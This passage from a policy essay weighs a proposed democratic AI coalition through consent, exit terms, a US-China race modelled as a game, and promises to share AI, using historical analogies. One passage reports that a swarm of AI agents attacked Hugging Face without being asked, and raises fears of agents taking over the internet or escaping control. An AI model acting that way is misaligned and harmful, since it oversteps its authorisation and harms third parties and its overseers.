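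Devereaux's own account of older empires suggests another explanation for the lack of opposition. He says that once states think resistance has failed, their interests reverse and they line up behind the winner, hoping to keep some autonomy. A lack of opposition can therefore mean that states are content or that they have given up. Devereaux has good grounds for believing that states were content in 2023, because they could still oppose the United States. If the coalition gained the monopoly that some of its supporters hope for, a lack of opposition would be much weaker evidence of contentment.

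Several middle powers, meaning countries with some weight of their own but far less than the United States or China, have been trying to keep their options open:

- In November 2025, a month before Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, its national AI programme released a version of its language model for South-East Asia built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.
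- Malaysia's deputy communications minister announced in May 2025 that the country would use Huawei chips in a national AI system. Her office withdrew the statement the next day.
- Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies so as not to be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the largest cloud companies. In February Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance.

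Countries can hedge in this way and still consent. When a country signs an American declaration despite having a Chinese model or a German partner in reserve, its signature is better evidence of willingness than that of a country with no alternative. But the hedging also shows that these governments do not want the exclusive relationship that a coalition built on denying technology to outsiders might require. Malaysia's quick retreat is the hardest case to interpret, because its government never publicly explained how much American displeasure contributed to it.

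### Those who never agreed

If every member had joined the coalition gladly and could leave at any time, the members would have no complaint, but a country outside it, such as Kenya, still might. Companies that form a cartel also agree freely, and their agreement harms their customers more as it becomes more effective.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The coalition could obey this rule and still seriously harm a non-member such as Kenya by buying up scarce chips or by getting every supplier to refuse to sell to it at the same time. Members of an alliance may go much further and use force against outsiders. Shortly before the siege of Naxos, Athens attacked Carystus, a city that had stayed out of the Delian League, and forced it to come to terms.

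The earlier reply that no state owes Kenya its chips is a fair answer to a demand for membership, but not to a complaint about harm, for example if coalition members used AI to weaken Kenya's cyberdefences. By consenting to the coalition, members can waive only their own complaints, not Kenya's. The coalition's obligations to outsiders depend on what it does to them. Whether outsiders should also help make its rules is a separate question.

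### What it would take to leave

Amodei explains how countries would join his coalition but not how they would leave. Withdrawing from a non-binding declaration is easy, as the Emirates' position in Pax Silica illustrates. But the declaration doesn't guarantee supplies to a country after it withdraws, so a country whose hospitals run on American AI may be unable to leave even though it is legally free to do so.

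A notice period would reduce the cost of being cut off. In the previous section's invented example, a country that suddenly lost its AI model lost $2.5 billion: $10 million a day for 200 days, plus $500 million to switch. If the coalition had to keep supplying the model for 90 days after giving notice, the country would be without it for 110 days and lose $1.6 billion. With 200 days' notice, the country would pay only the $500 million. Existing treaties often allow more time. NATO members have had the right to leave on a year's notice since 1969, and the European Union allows two years for negotiating a departure.

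To be useful, the notice period would have to give the departing country time to copy its data out in a form that other systems can read, test a replacement, and retrain the staff who use it. Its installed chips would also have to keep working without permission from abroad. They normally do now, but a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. If manufacturers later added a way to disable chips remotely, the treaty would have to forbid its use against a member that had left lawfully. Weapons and hospital systems would need security updates for longer than a year, because their replacements take longer to test.

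The country would also need legal protection. The treaty should bar other members from punishing a lawful exit with sanctions or by seizing the departing country's investments, and should send disputes to arbitrators whom no single member appoints. American export licences would be a particular difficulty, because the government issues them under domestic law and can revoke them. Even a ratified treaty would not remove this risk entirely, because American courts follow a later Act of Congress over an earlier treaty when the two conflict.

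The coalition can reasonably worry about making exit too easy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea built up nuclear expertise and facilities while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006. A member of the coalition might similarly collect advanced chips and then leave so that it could sell China access to them.

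Some obligations could therefore continue after a country left. It could keep the chips it had bought, but would still have to accept inspections and a ban on passing them to an adversary. It would be free of the coalition's foreign policy, its joint defence plans and any new rules. The supplier could also deposit a working copy of its model in a neutral country such as Switzerland, which would release it if the supplier cut off a member unlawfully. Thieves would try to steal the copy, so the supplier would probably agree to deposit only an older model, but that could still keep a hospital running while the country looked for a new supplier.

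## "If we do not, a worse power will"

Supporters of a democratic AI coalition argue that we should take control because a worse power, China, will take it if we do not. Athens could point to Persia in the same way when it forced Naxos back into the Delian League. The argument is tempting because it lets us compare the harm we do with the harm somebody else might have done, and nobody can check what that harm would have been.

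The argument needs five premises:

1. The rival will act if we do not.
2. The rival's control would be worse than ours.
3. Our acting will prevent it.
4. No third course would do so at a lower cost.
5. The expected gain outweighs the harm we do.

A person who gives each of the first four claims an 80% chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should give all four together only a 41% chance. That could still be enough to justify acting, since people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But the burden of the precaution has to be reasonable, and in politics it often falls on other people.

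### New Guinea, 1883

The Netherlands claimed the western half of New Guinea, but in early 1883 no European state had claimed the east. Thomas McIlwraith, the premier of the British colony of Queensland, feared that Germany soon would. On his orders, a magistrate named Henry Chester raised the British flag at Port Moresby on 4 April and claimed the eastern half.

Lord Derby, the colonial secretary in London, rejected the claim. He thought a colony had no power to annex land, and he saw no sign that any foreign government wanted this territory. In November 1884 Germany took the north-east, and Britain hurried to declare a protectorate over the south-east.

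So McIlwraith was right that a rival would act, and probably right that an earlier British claim would have kept the Germans out. But his attempt may have hastened the German one, because it gave German firms trading in the nearby islands reason to fear that the Australians would exclude them.

Whether German rule was worse depends on who was comparing. Queenslanders did not want German neighbours, but New Guineans had reason to fear both Germany and Queensland. Many labourers died on the plantations of the private company that ran the German territory until 1899. Queensland's sugar planters were also taking workers from islands off New Guinea, and a royal commission found in 1885 that recruiters had tricked or kidnapped hundreds of them. Officials in London already distrusted Queensland because of how it treated islanders, which was one reason they did not want it to govern more of them.

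As a third option, Britain could perhaps have offered Germany terms like those it agreed with France over the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu). In 1878 Britain and France, each worried that the other would annex the islands, promised to respect their independence. The promise largely held until 1906, when they set up a joint government. In any case, the danger to Queensland turned out to be small, since Australian troops captured German New Guinea within two months of the start of the First World War.

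### Afghanistan, 1839

Lord Auckland, the governor-general of India, made the opposite mistake to Derby and overestimated a rival. In November 1837 a Persian army encouraged by Russia besieged Herat, in what is now western Afghanistan, and a Russian envoy reached Kabul the next month. Auckland feared that Russia would gain a base from which to threaten India. On 1 October 1838 he announced that Britain would replace Dost Mohammad, the ruler of Kabul, with the exiled king Shah Shuja.

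The Persians had already given up the siege on 9 September, after Britain sent troops to an island in the Persian Gulf. Russia disowned its envoy and recalled its minister from Persia. When Auckland learned that Herat was safe, he reduced the expedition but did not cancel it.

Auckland's third option was to work with Dost Mohammad, who had preferred a British alliance to a Russian one. Alexander Burnes, the British envoy in Kabul, favoured this. But Dost Mohammad also wanted Peshawar back from the Sikhs, who were Britain's allies, and Auckland would not help him get it.

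British troops took Kabul in August 1839. In November 1841 residents rose against them and a crowd killed Burnes. About 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers left Kabul in January 1842, and within about a week most of them were dead or captive. Another British army destroyed the city's great bazaar that autumn in revenge, then left Afghanistan. Dost Mohammad was back on his throne in 1843.

Two cases are too few to show how often fear of a rival is justified. But Auckland went ahead with his invasion after the main reason for it had gone, partly because he had never said what would make him call it off. A coalition could avoid this mistake by stating, when it imposes restrictions, what evidence about China would lead it to lift them.

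### The argument applied to China

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could catch up by stealing American research and building power stations faster than the Americans. In the second of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China gets more use out of them because the state has pushed companies and ministries to adopt them quickly. Its military hackers have broken into infrastructure in most countries. In a race this close, Anthropic expects companies to release models without prudent safety checks and governments to hesitate before regulating them.

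The first premise is true in one sense, because China is already building advanced AI and would continue whatever the democracies did. It is less certain that China could take the lead. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American high score on an index that combines many tests. Such estimates miss models that companies don't release publicly, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first released only to selected partners. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the Americans are ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

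For the second premise, sources independent of Anthropic provide strong evidence of AI-powered repression. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app used by police in Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding their front doors. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after protests, and that the technology helped them suppress later protests.

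This shows how the Chinese government treats people it already rules, but it is weaker evidence about what a Chinese lead in AI would mean for Brazilians. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need to keep up, but he thinks Amodei is too quick to infer Chinese military domination from such a lead. Winning a war with drones also takes factories, minerals, energy and trained people, and a small lead in models might disappear with the next release. Anthropic answers that the Chinese military is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could deploy a new capability within weeks.

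The third premise depends largely on whether denying chips to China works. Trump doubts it, saying on 20 November, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began and is still falling behind. It cites a forecast that Huawei's output will fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. But it also warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. If so, even a large American lead in models might not prevent the outcome Anthropic fears.

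### Whether anyone would control the winner

Tegmark, who calls the contest a suicide race, would reject the second premise. If nobody can control the winning AI, an American system would be no safer than a Chinese one.

*The Hopium Wars* challenges developers of potentially uncontrollable AI to publish a plan for controlling it. It rejects any company's claim to have a secret plan, because a company that had one would want its competitors to use it too, in case they finished first. It also calls on developers to quantify the risk, as aircraft makers do. Jet engines fail less than 0.0001% of the time per hour of flight, and the paper argues that AI developers should have to offer the same kind of guarantee before they start building.

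Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He believes it is possible to build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

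If Amodei is right, it still matters who wins, because a careful developer would run a smaller risk than a careless one. But the careful developer needs time, and a close race takes that time away, so racing makes the second premise less true even on Amodei's view.

### The security dilemma

Another objection is that the race may provoke the rival. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described a "security dilemma", in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours see a threat and arm too, and all end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

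AI that finds security flaws is very hard to classify in this way. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than they had in all of 2025. A hacker could use the same ability to break in. One Chinese analyst responded that China was "still sharpening our swords" when the other side had suddenly mounted an automatic Gatling gun.

Aschenbrenner's predictions would alarm Beijing even more, since he thinks the leader in AI might be able to destroy another country's nuclear forces. A country that believed this would have a reason to act before the lead became permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

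The British invasion of Afghanistan may have helped prompt the sort of Russian advance that Auckland had hoped to discourage. In November 1839, three months after the British took Kabul, Russia sent an army towards Khiva in Central Asia, but it turned back in the snow. Historians disagree about how far the British invasion prompted the expedition.

The coalition's defenders can reply that restraint reassures only a rival that is mainly afraid, and that an ambitious one would take advantage of it. China's big state programmes for making chips began before the American controls, which suggests that it wanted to lead anyway. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also recommend extending the American lead, to buy time for managing the risks and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But a frightened China and an ambitious one would both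 build chips as fast as they could, so the Americans can't easily tell which one they are facing.

### A game with two players

Game theory can show how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the United States and China each choose either to race to develop AI or to pace it, which means developing it slowly enough to keep it safe. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists the American payoff first.

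| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer the outcome in which both pace. If *p* is the chance that China paces, pacing is worth 4*p* to the United States on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. China faces the same calculation, so if each country thinks the other is as likely to race as to pace, both should race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

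Suppose the lone racer's payoff is 5 instead of 3, because a country that gets far enough ahead can dominate the other. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 4*p* from pacing. Trust no longer helps, because the Americans would do better by racing even if they were certain that China would pace, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paced.

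Tegmark's objection changes the numbers again. Suppose a racing country has a 40% chance of losing control of its AI, and count that outcome as 0. The lone racer's 5 is then worth only 3 on average, and if both race, each expects 1.2. Pacing becomes the better choice once *p* exceeds about 55%. Any risk above 20% makes racing alone worse than pacing together. The two governments would still need some trust, but less of it, because each would also fear losing control of its own AI.

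The game also treats each choice as final, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line. Suppose the payoffs arrive every month, and a country that secretly races gets 5 a month for three months before the other side notices and races too. Compared with pacing, the country gains 3 in total over those three months but then loses 2 a month, so after two more months it is worse off. Quick detection can therefore make pacing worthwhile even in the harsher game, provided that a three-month head start does not decide the contest, as it might if AI became able to improve itself very quickly.

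### Amodei's proposal to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which employees of AI companies signed in July, described the same trap, in which each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei (2026) agreed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers must slow down. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. He worries that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

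He proposed three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and check that they complied.

According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei also thinks that greatly reducing the danger would take an extra year or two. If the lead is about seven months, the democracies can't get that much time by slowing down alone. They would need a longer lead or an agreement with China, and Amodei wants both. They may be able to slow down a little more than he thinks, because Chinese laboratories that keep up partly by copying American models would have less to copy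 if American progress slowed.

Seeking a longer lead may make the agreement harder to get. China's state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back, as Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. The newspaper has its own motives, but the game shows why Beijing might agree. If China had to pace with too few chips and accept second place, mutual pacing might be worth only 3 to it instead of 4. Racing would then be at least as good as pacing for China, whatever the Americans did. A workable agreement would have to offer China more, perhaps chips that inspectors could monitor. Export controls could help persuade China to negotiate, but the United States might have to relax some of them once talks began.

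If Amodei's evaluators published their findings, China could learn whether American companies were really pacing their AI development, which could help build trust. But the United States would learn nothing about Chinese laboratories unless Beijing admitted evaluators too.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might protect Anthropic's position, but it could also cost the company revenue, and the outside evaluators could embarrass it.

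### The American–Chinese dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In Washington in September, they added a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. On or shortly before 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

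The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details.

On the day of the meeting, however, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect the same day (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

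None of the measures announced by early December limits how fast either country may develop AI. The incident channel is still useful because neither government wants to mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. But the channel does little to raise *p*, because a country could report every accident and still keep racing.

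Verification would do more, but it is not ready. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, says the Americans do not yet have the technology to be confident that China had stopped. He also thinks a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate a slowdown only after an AI disaster has killed people.

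The 1972 arms agreements relied on satellites that could count Soviet missile silos. Satellites can't show what a data centre is computing, but they can show the building, and a large one uses a great deal of electricity. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country could use alone and others that would need both. The coalition's supporters can fairly say that no third course is available yet, but not that none is possible. If they justify a race by the lack of a third course, they should be helping to create one.

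Much also depends on how the leaders see the payoffs. In September Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", which is how a player in the harsher game would think. In November he worried that the technology "may be too super". If he and Xi both came to fear their own AI more than each other's, an agreement would need less trust.

### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Suppose all five premises are true and acting does lead to a better result than leaving things to the rival. Bernard Williams thought a better result might still not settle what we should do. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who hates chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that makes them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who would pursue the research much more enthusiastically. A utilitarian would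 tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored two important things: each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is.

Anthropic was founded on a similar calculation. Amodei hoped the company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would have been without Anthropic. But George would be taking a job that somebody else would fill anyway, whereas a new AI company adds a competitor. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

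Jonathan Glover had more sympathy for the excuse. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he accepted that it can sometimes be right to do what somebody else would otherwise do, but he insisted on counting all the effects, including the encouragement we give to others. He also warned that a harm still counts when each person's share of it is tiny. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No single bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone's lunch, but together they leave the villagers hungry. Every company in an AI race can say that its contribution to the speed is too small to matter.

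Glover's point about encouragement applies especially to rivals. When the US government says it must race because China will, it gives the Chinese government a reason to say the same. Each government's decision to race helps to make the other's excuse true, whereas George's decision does not make the other chemist any keener on weapons.

Williams thought we should sometimes do harm ourselves to prevent something worse. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it, although he would still have killed a man. But the villagers understand the offer and beg Jim to accept, while the New Guineans of 1883 had no chance to say whether they would rather be ruled by Queensland, Germany or neither.

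## The promise to share later

In Williams's story, Jim has to trust the captain to free the other nineteen villagers after Jim shoots one, when the captain will still have all the guns. Countries that support a democratic AI coalition now in return for a share of AI later would take a similar risk.

The coalition's supporters tend not to distinguish between three promises, so it is often unclear what countries outside the coalition would get a share of. Suppose an American company's AI designs a malaria vaccine. If Kenya can buy the vaccine at an affordable price, it shares in the benefits of AI. If Kenyan scientists can use the model themselves to work on diseases the company ignored, Kenya has access to the technology. If Kenya has a vote on who may use the model and for what, it shares power over the technology.

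A promise to share benefits is much easier to make and keep than a promise to share power. A country that ships vaccines gives up little except money. If it hands over chips or models, it gives up some of its lead in AI, and if it gives other countries a vote on its decisions, it loses some of its freedom to act.

### What the coalition texts offer

Amodei is most specific about benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guesses that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" has developing economies growing by 20% a year, which would make them six times as large after a decade. He presents these as hopes, so if Kenya grew by only 5% a year, nobody would have broken a promise.

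In the same essay, Amodei makes a real offer to share the benefits of AI, but he gives no date. The offer would also leave power with the democracies, since he wants them to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world and hopes they can turn their superiority into "a durable advantage".

Amodei's June 2026 essay adds access to chips, which members would share freely with one another. He hopes that the whole world would "eventually join", but says openly that, even if that proves impossible, the coalition would leave democracies best placed to contain and outcompete repressive governments. The plan would therefore work for its founders whether or not everyone else ever joined.

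Aschenbrenner is the only one of these writers who clearly offers to share power, though only with close allies. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against a third country without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, partly because allies could check how the United States used superintelligence.

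Other countries, including non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that nobody in the alliance would use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their superintelligence projects and accept limits on potentially military uses. China would get its offer once it was clear that the United States was going to win.

Altman offered access mainly through American firms, but he also suggested an investment fund to help countries expand their own computing power if they accepted democratic rules for AI.

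| Text | Benefits | Access | Power | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Yes, for non-democracies too | Pooled among close allies | A say over use, for close allies | No rival project; safety commitments |
| Altman, July 2024 | Yes | Through American firms, perhaps with a fund | Ideas for new global bodies | Democratic rules for AI |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Yes, for more and more countries | Not specified | No | Support for the coalition's strategy |
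| Zelikow and colleagues, December 2024 | Discussed, not promised | Scientific findings for everyone | No | Ability and willingness, for the inner circle |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Not among his five defences | No | No | None |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Through trade | For sale to partners | No | None stated |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Yes, with help for developing countries | Chips shared among members | Each state over its own affairs | The coalition's standards |

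None of the seven sets a date for sharing or says who would decide whether a country had met the conditions.

### The commitment problem

A promise to share later faces what economists call a commitment problem. People can gain by making a promise now but have no reason to keep it later, and everyone can see this in advance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coalition's leaders gain 10 from other countries' support while competing with China, and lose 6 by sharing AI later. They end up 4 better off by making the promise and keeping it. But when the time comes to share, they have already had the support. If they would lose 8 in trade, minerals and goodwill by breaking the promise, they will keep it. If their lead is so large that other countries can hurt them by only 1, they will be 5 better off breaking it.

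Countries that foresee this will withhold their support, and the leaders will lose the 4 they could have gained. So the leaders themselves have a reason to want a promise they cannot break.

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* gives some reason to expect the second case. He worries that each generation of AI can help build the next, so whoever is ahead may get further ahead and become hard to catch. He is thinking of an autocracy, but a democracy in that position would also need partners less.

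Aschenbrenner objects to a safety treaty with China because the advantage from breaking it would be too great. The same objection applies to American promises, and Situational Awareness concedes that "it will be difficult for anyone to resist" using such power to crush opposition.

Real governments do keep some promises that cost them more than they gain, out of conscience or because courts and newspapers hold them to their word. But the government that has to keep the promise may not be the one that made it. Something like this happened to the atomic collaboration between the United States and Britain, which Aschenbrenner takes as his model. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died the next April. In August 1946 Congress passed a law against sharing atomic secrets with any country. Most of its members knew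 nothing of the secret agreements with Britain.

Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948. Full collaboration resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb and the Soviet launch of Sputnik had alarmed Washington.

Britain made a promise of this kind to India. On 20 August 1917 Edwin Montagu, the secretary of state for India, told the Commons that British policy was "the progressive realisation of responsible government in India". This made Macaulay's hope of 1833 official policy, at a time when Britain needed Indian soldiers for the First World War. But Montagu added that the British government and its officials in India "must be judges of the time and measure of each advance".

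An Act of 1919 put elected Indian ministers in charge of matters such as education and health in the provinces, while British governors kept control of the police. It also required a review after ten years, which London assigned to seven members of the British Parliament, none of them Indian. India became independent in 1947, after mass campaigns and the Second World War, which left Britain much weaker.

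The declaration still helped Indian politicians, who could quote it back at a government that found it hard to disown. But it gave them no way to show that Britain was late in fulfilling it.

### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953, Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers hand over uranium from their own stocks to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* (Nephew and Bowen, 2025) explains that he was trying to deal with both the risk that countries would use nuclear weapons and the risk that more countries would get them.

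The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but the superpowers never gave it the large stock of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described. The United States mostly shared nuclear technology through separate agreements with dozens of countries, which let it choose the partners and the terms. It supplied research reactors and trained foreign scientists. South Korea started up its first American research reactor in 1962 and now gets about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power.

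India, however, used the same kind of help to build a nuclear device. Canada supplied a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States provided 21 tons of heavy water to run it. The Americans also trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists and engineers. India promised to use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier had secured international inspections. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor, and called it a peaceful explosion.

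The United States then went back on a promise of its own. In 1963 it had agreed to supply fuel for a power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, for thirty years. In 1978 Congress passed a law that stopped such exports to countries that would not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. India refused, objecting that inspectors already had access to Tarapur and that the agreement required nothing more. American shipments ended a few years later, and France took over the supply in 1982.

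Access was shared, often usefully, but the arrangement depended on a vague condition that India could interpret in its own favour and on an American law that Congress could change. An AI agreement that allowed only "peaceful" or "democratic" uses would have both weaknesses.

The nuclear powers were slower to give up power. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, they promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but set no date. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, yet all five recognised nuclear powers still have them. The treaty was due to run for 25 years, so the other members could at first threaten not to renew it. They gave up that leverage in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely.

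### COVAX and Intelsat

The World Health Organization and two vaccine alliances set up COVAX in 2020 to pool countries' money and buy Covid-19 vaccines for rich and poor countries. Unlike the nuclear promises, it had a clear target: two billion doses delivered by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth dose on 15 January 2022. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

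COVAX was short of cash in 2020, when rich governments were signing their own contracts with the manufacturers. It also relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government held back nearly all vaccine exports, and supplies to COVAX did not resume until November. Many of the doses that rich countries later donated were close to their expiry dates. COVAX eventually delivered nearly two billion doses, but it took until 2023.

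Nobody had to be dishonest for this to happen. Indian ministers were answerable to Indians, who were dying, and the governments of rich democracies also served their own voters first. Accountability to voters is one of the best arguments for trusting a democracy with AI, but it can also make a democracy worse at keeping promises to foreigners. If computing power ran short during a large cyberattack, an American president would find it very hard to give Kenyan hospitals priority over American ones.

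Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, did better. When it began in August 1964, the American company Comsat held 61% of the shares and the votes that went with them. New members could reduce that share, but the original terms kept it from falling below 50.6%. Comsat also managed the system, so the other countries had invested in something the Americans controlled.

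However, the original agreement was interim and required the members to start work on permanent terms by 1969. Under those terms, which took effect in 1973, each member's share followed its use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board. As other countries made more calls, Comsat's share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s, without the US government having to decide to give up each part of it.

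The United States also had good reasons to want partners. A satellite call from New York to Paris needs a ground station at each end, so American users gained from every country that joined. The Europeans could also build their own system. When the United States offered to launch a Franco-German satellite only if it did not compete with Intelsat, the Europeans developed their own rocket, Ariane.

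AI for medicine or trade could work in a similar way, because foreign customers and foreign data make the service more valuable. Military AI gains much less from foreign users than a telephone network does. The United States kept its military communications on separate satellites, so it gave up little of its military lead by sharing Intelsat.

### Making the promise binding

Setting a date can change a promise a great deal. In 1916 Congress promised the Philippines independence as soon as they had a "stable government". Five years later an American mission reported that it was too soon to leave. In 1934 Congress replaced that condition with a ten-year transition, and the Philippines became independent on 4 July 1946, the date the law required, despite a Japanese occupation.

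The United States granted the Philippines independence partly out of self-interest. American sugar producers wanted tariffs on Philippine sugar, and labour unions wanted to keep Filipino workers out. But the United States also handed over the Panama Canal on the last day of 1999, as a 1977 treaty required, even though it had invaded Panama ten years earlier.

If a coalition needs conditions as well as a date, a country should be able to tell whether it has met them. "No surveillance software on this list, and two inspections a year" is much easier to check than "shares our values". Even with clear conditions, it matters who decides whether a country has met them. North Macedonia became a candidate to join the European Union in 2005, and from 2009 the European Commission recommended opening talks, but any single member could stop the process. Greece objected to the country's name, so North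 Macedonia changed it in 2019. France then blocked the talks, and Bulgaria blocked them the following year.

A coalition could instead let an independent panel decide, provided the leading country could not disable it. The World Trade Organization's appeals court lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. An AI treaty could avoid this by keeping panel members in office until their successors were appointed.

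Placing assets outside the leader's control addresses the commitment problem more directly. In the earlier example, the leaders saved 6 by breaking the promise and lost only 1. If they had first deposited something worth 6 that they would forfeit by breaking the promise, they would lose 7 instead of 1, so they would do better to keep it.

The uranium bank that Eisenhower proposed in 1953 shows how this could work. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept 90 tonnes of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that accept its safeguards and lose their usual supplier. A reserve for AI would need working data centres in several countries, under international ownership, with chips and models already installed. If a coalition instead promised computing time on American machines, its members would be in the same position as COVAX, which had contracts but no factory.

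Other countries could also build advanced AI of their own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a joint project among "bridge powers", meaning countries other than the two AI superpowers, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. It urges them to act before their dependence deepens, though they are already far behind. The paper forecast that American companies would spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion. A joint project might never catch up, but even a weaker alternative would mean the leaders lose more if they break their promise to share.

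Voting shares can change by formula, as Intelsat's did. When they change by negotiation, the leading country can delay the change. Members of the International Monetary Fund agreed in 2010 to give more votes to countries such as China and India, but this took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress had to approve it. The distribution of votes also depends on which formula is chosen. If votes in an AI coalition followed the use of computing power, the United States would probably keep most of them. Giving some weight to population would favour India, and giving each country an equal vote would favour small states.

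None of these devices would stop a country whose lead was unassailable, because it could seize the reserve and ignore the judges. They have to start working while the leader still needs other countries. A coalition could share a little each year in return for that year's support, so no member ever had to trust it with much. If it stopped sharing, the members could stop cooperating while they still had leverage.

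### Whether the conditions have to come first

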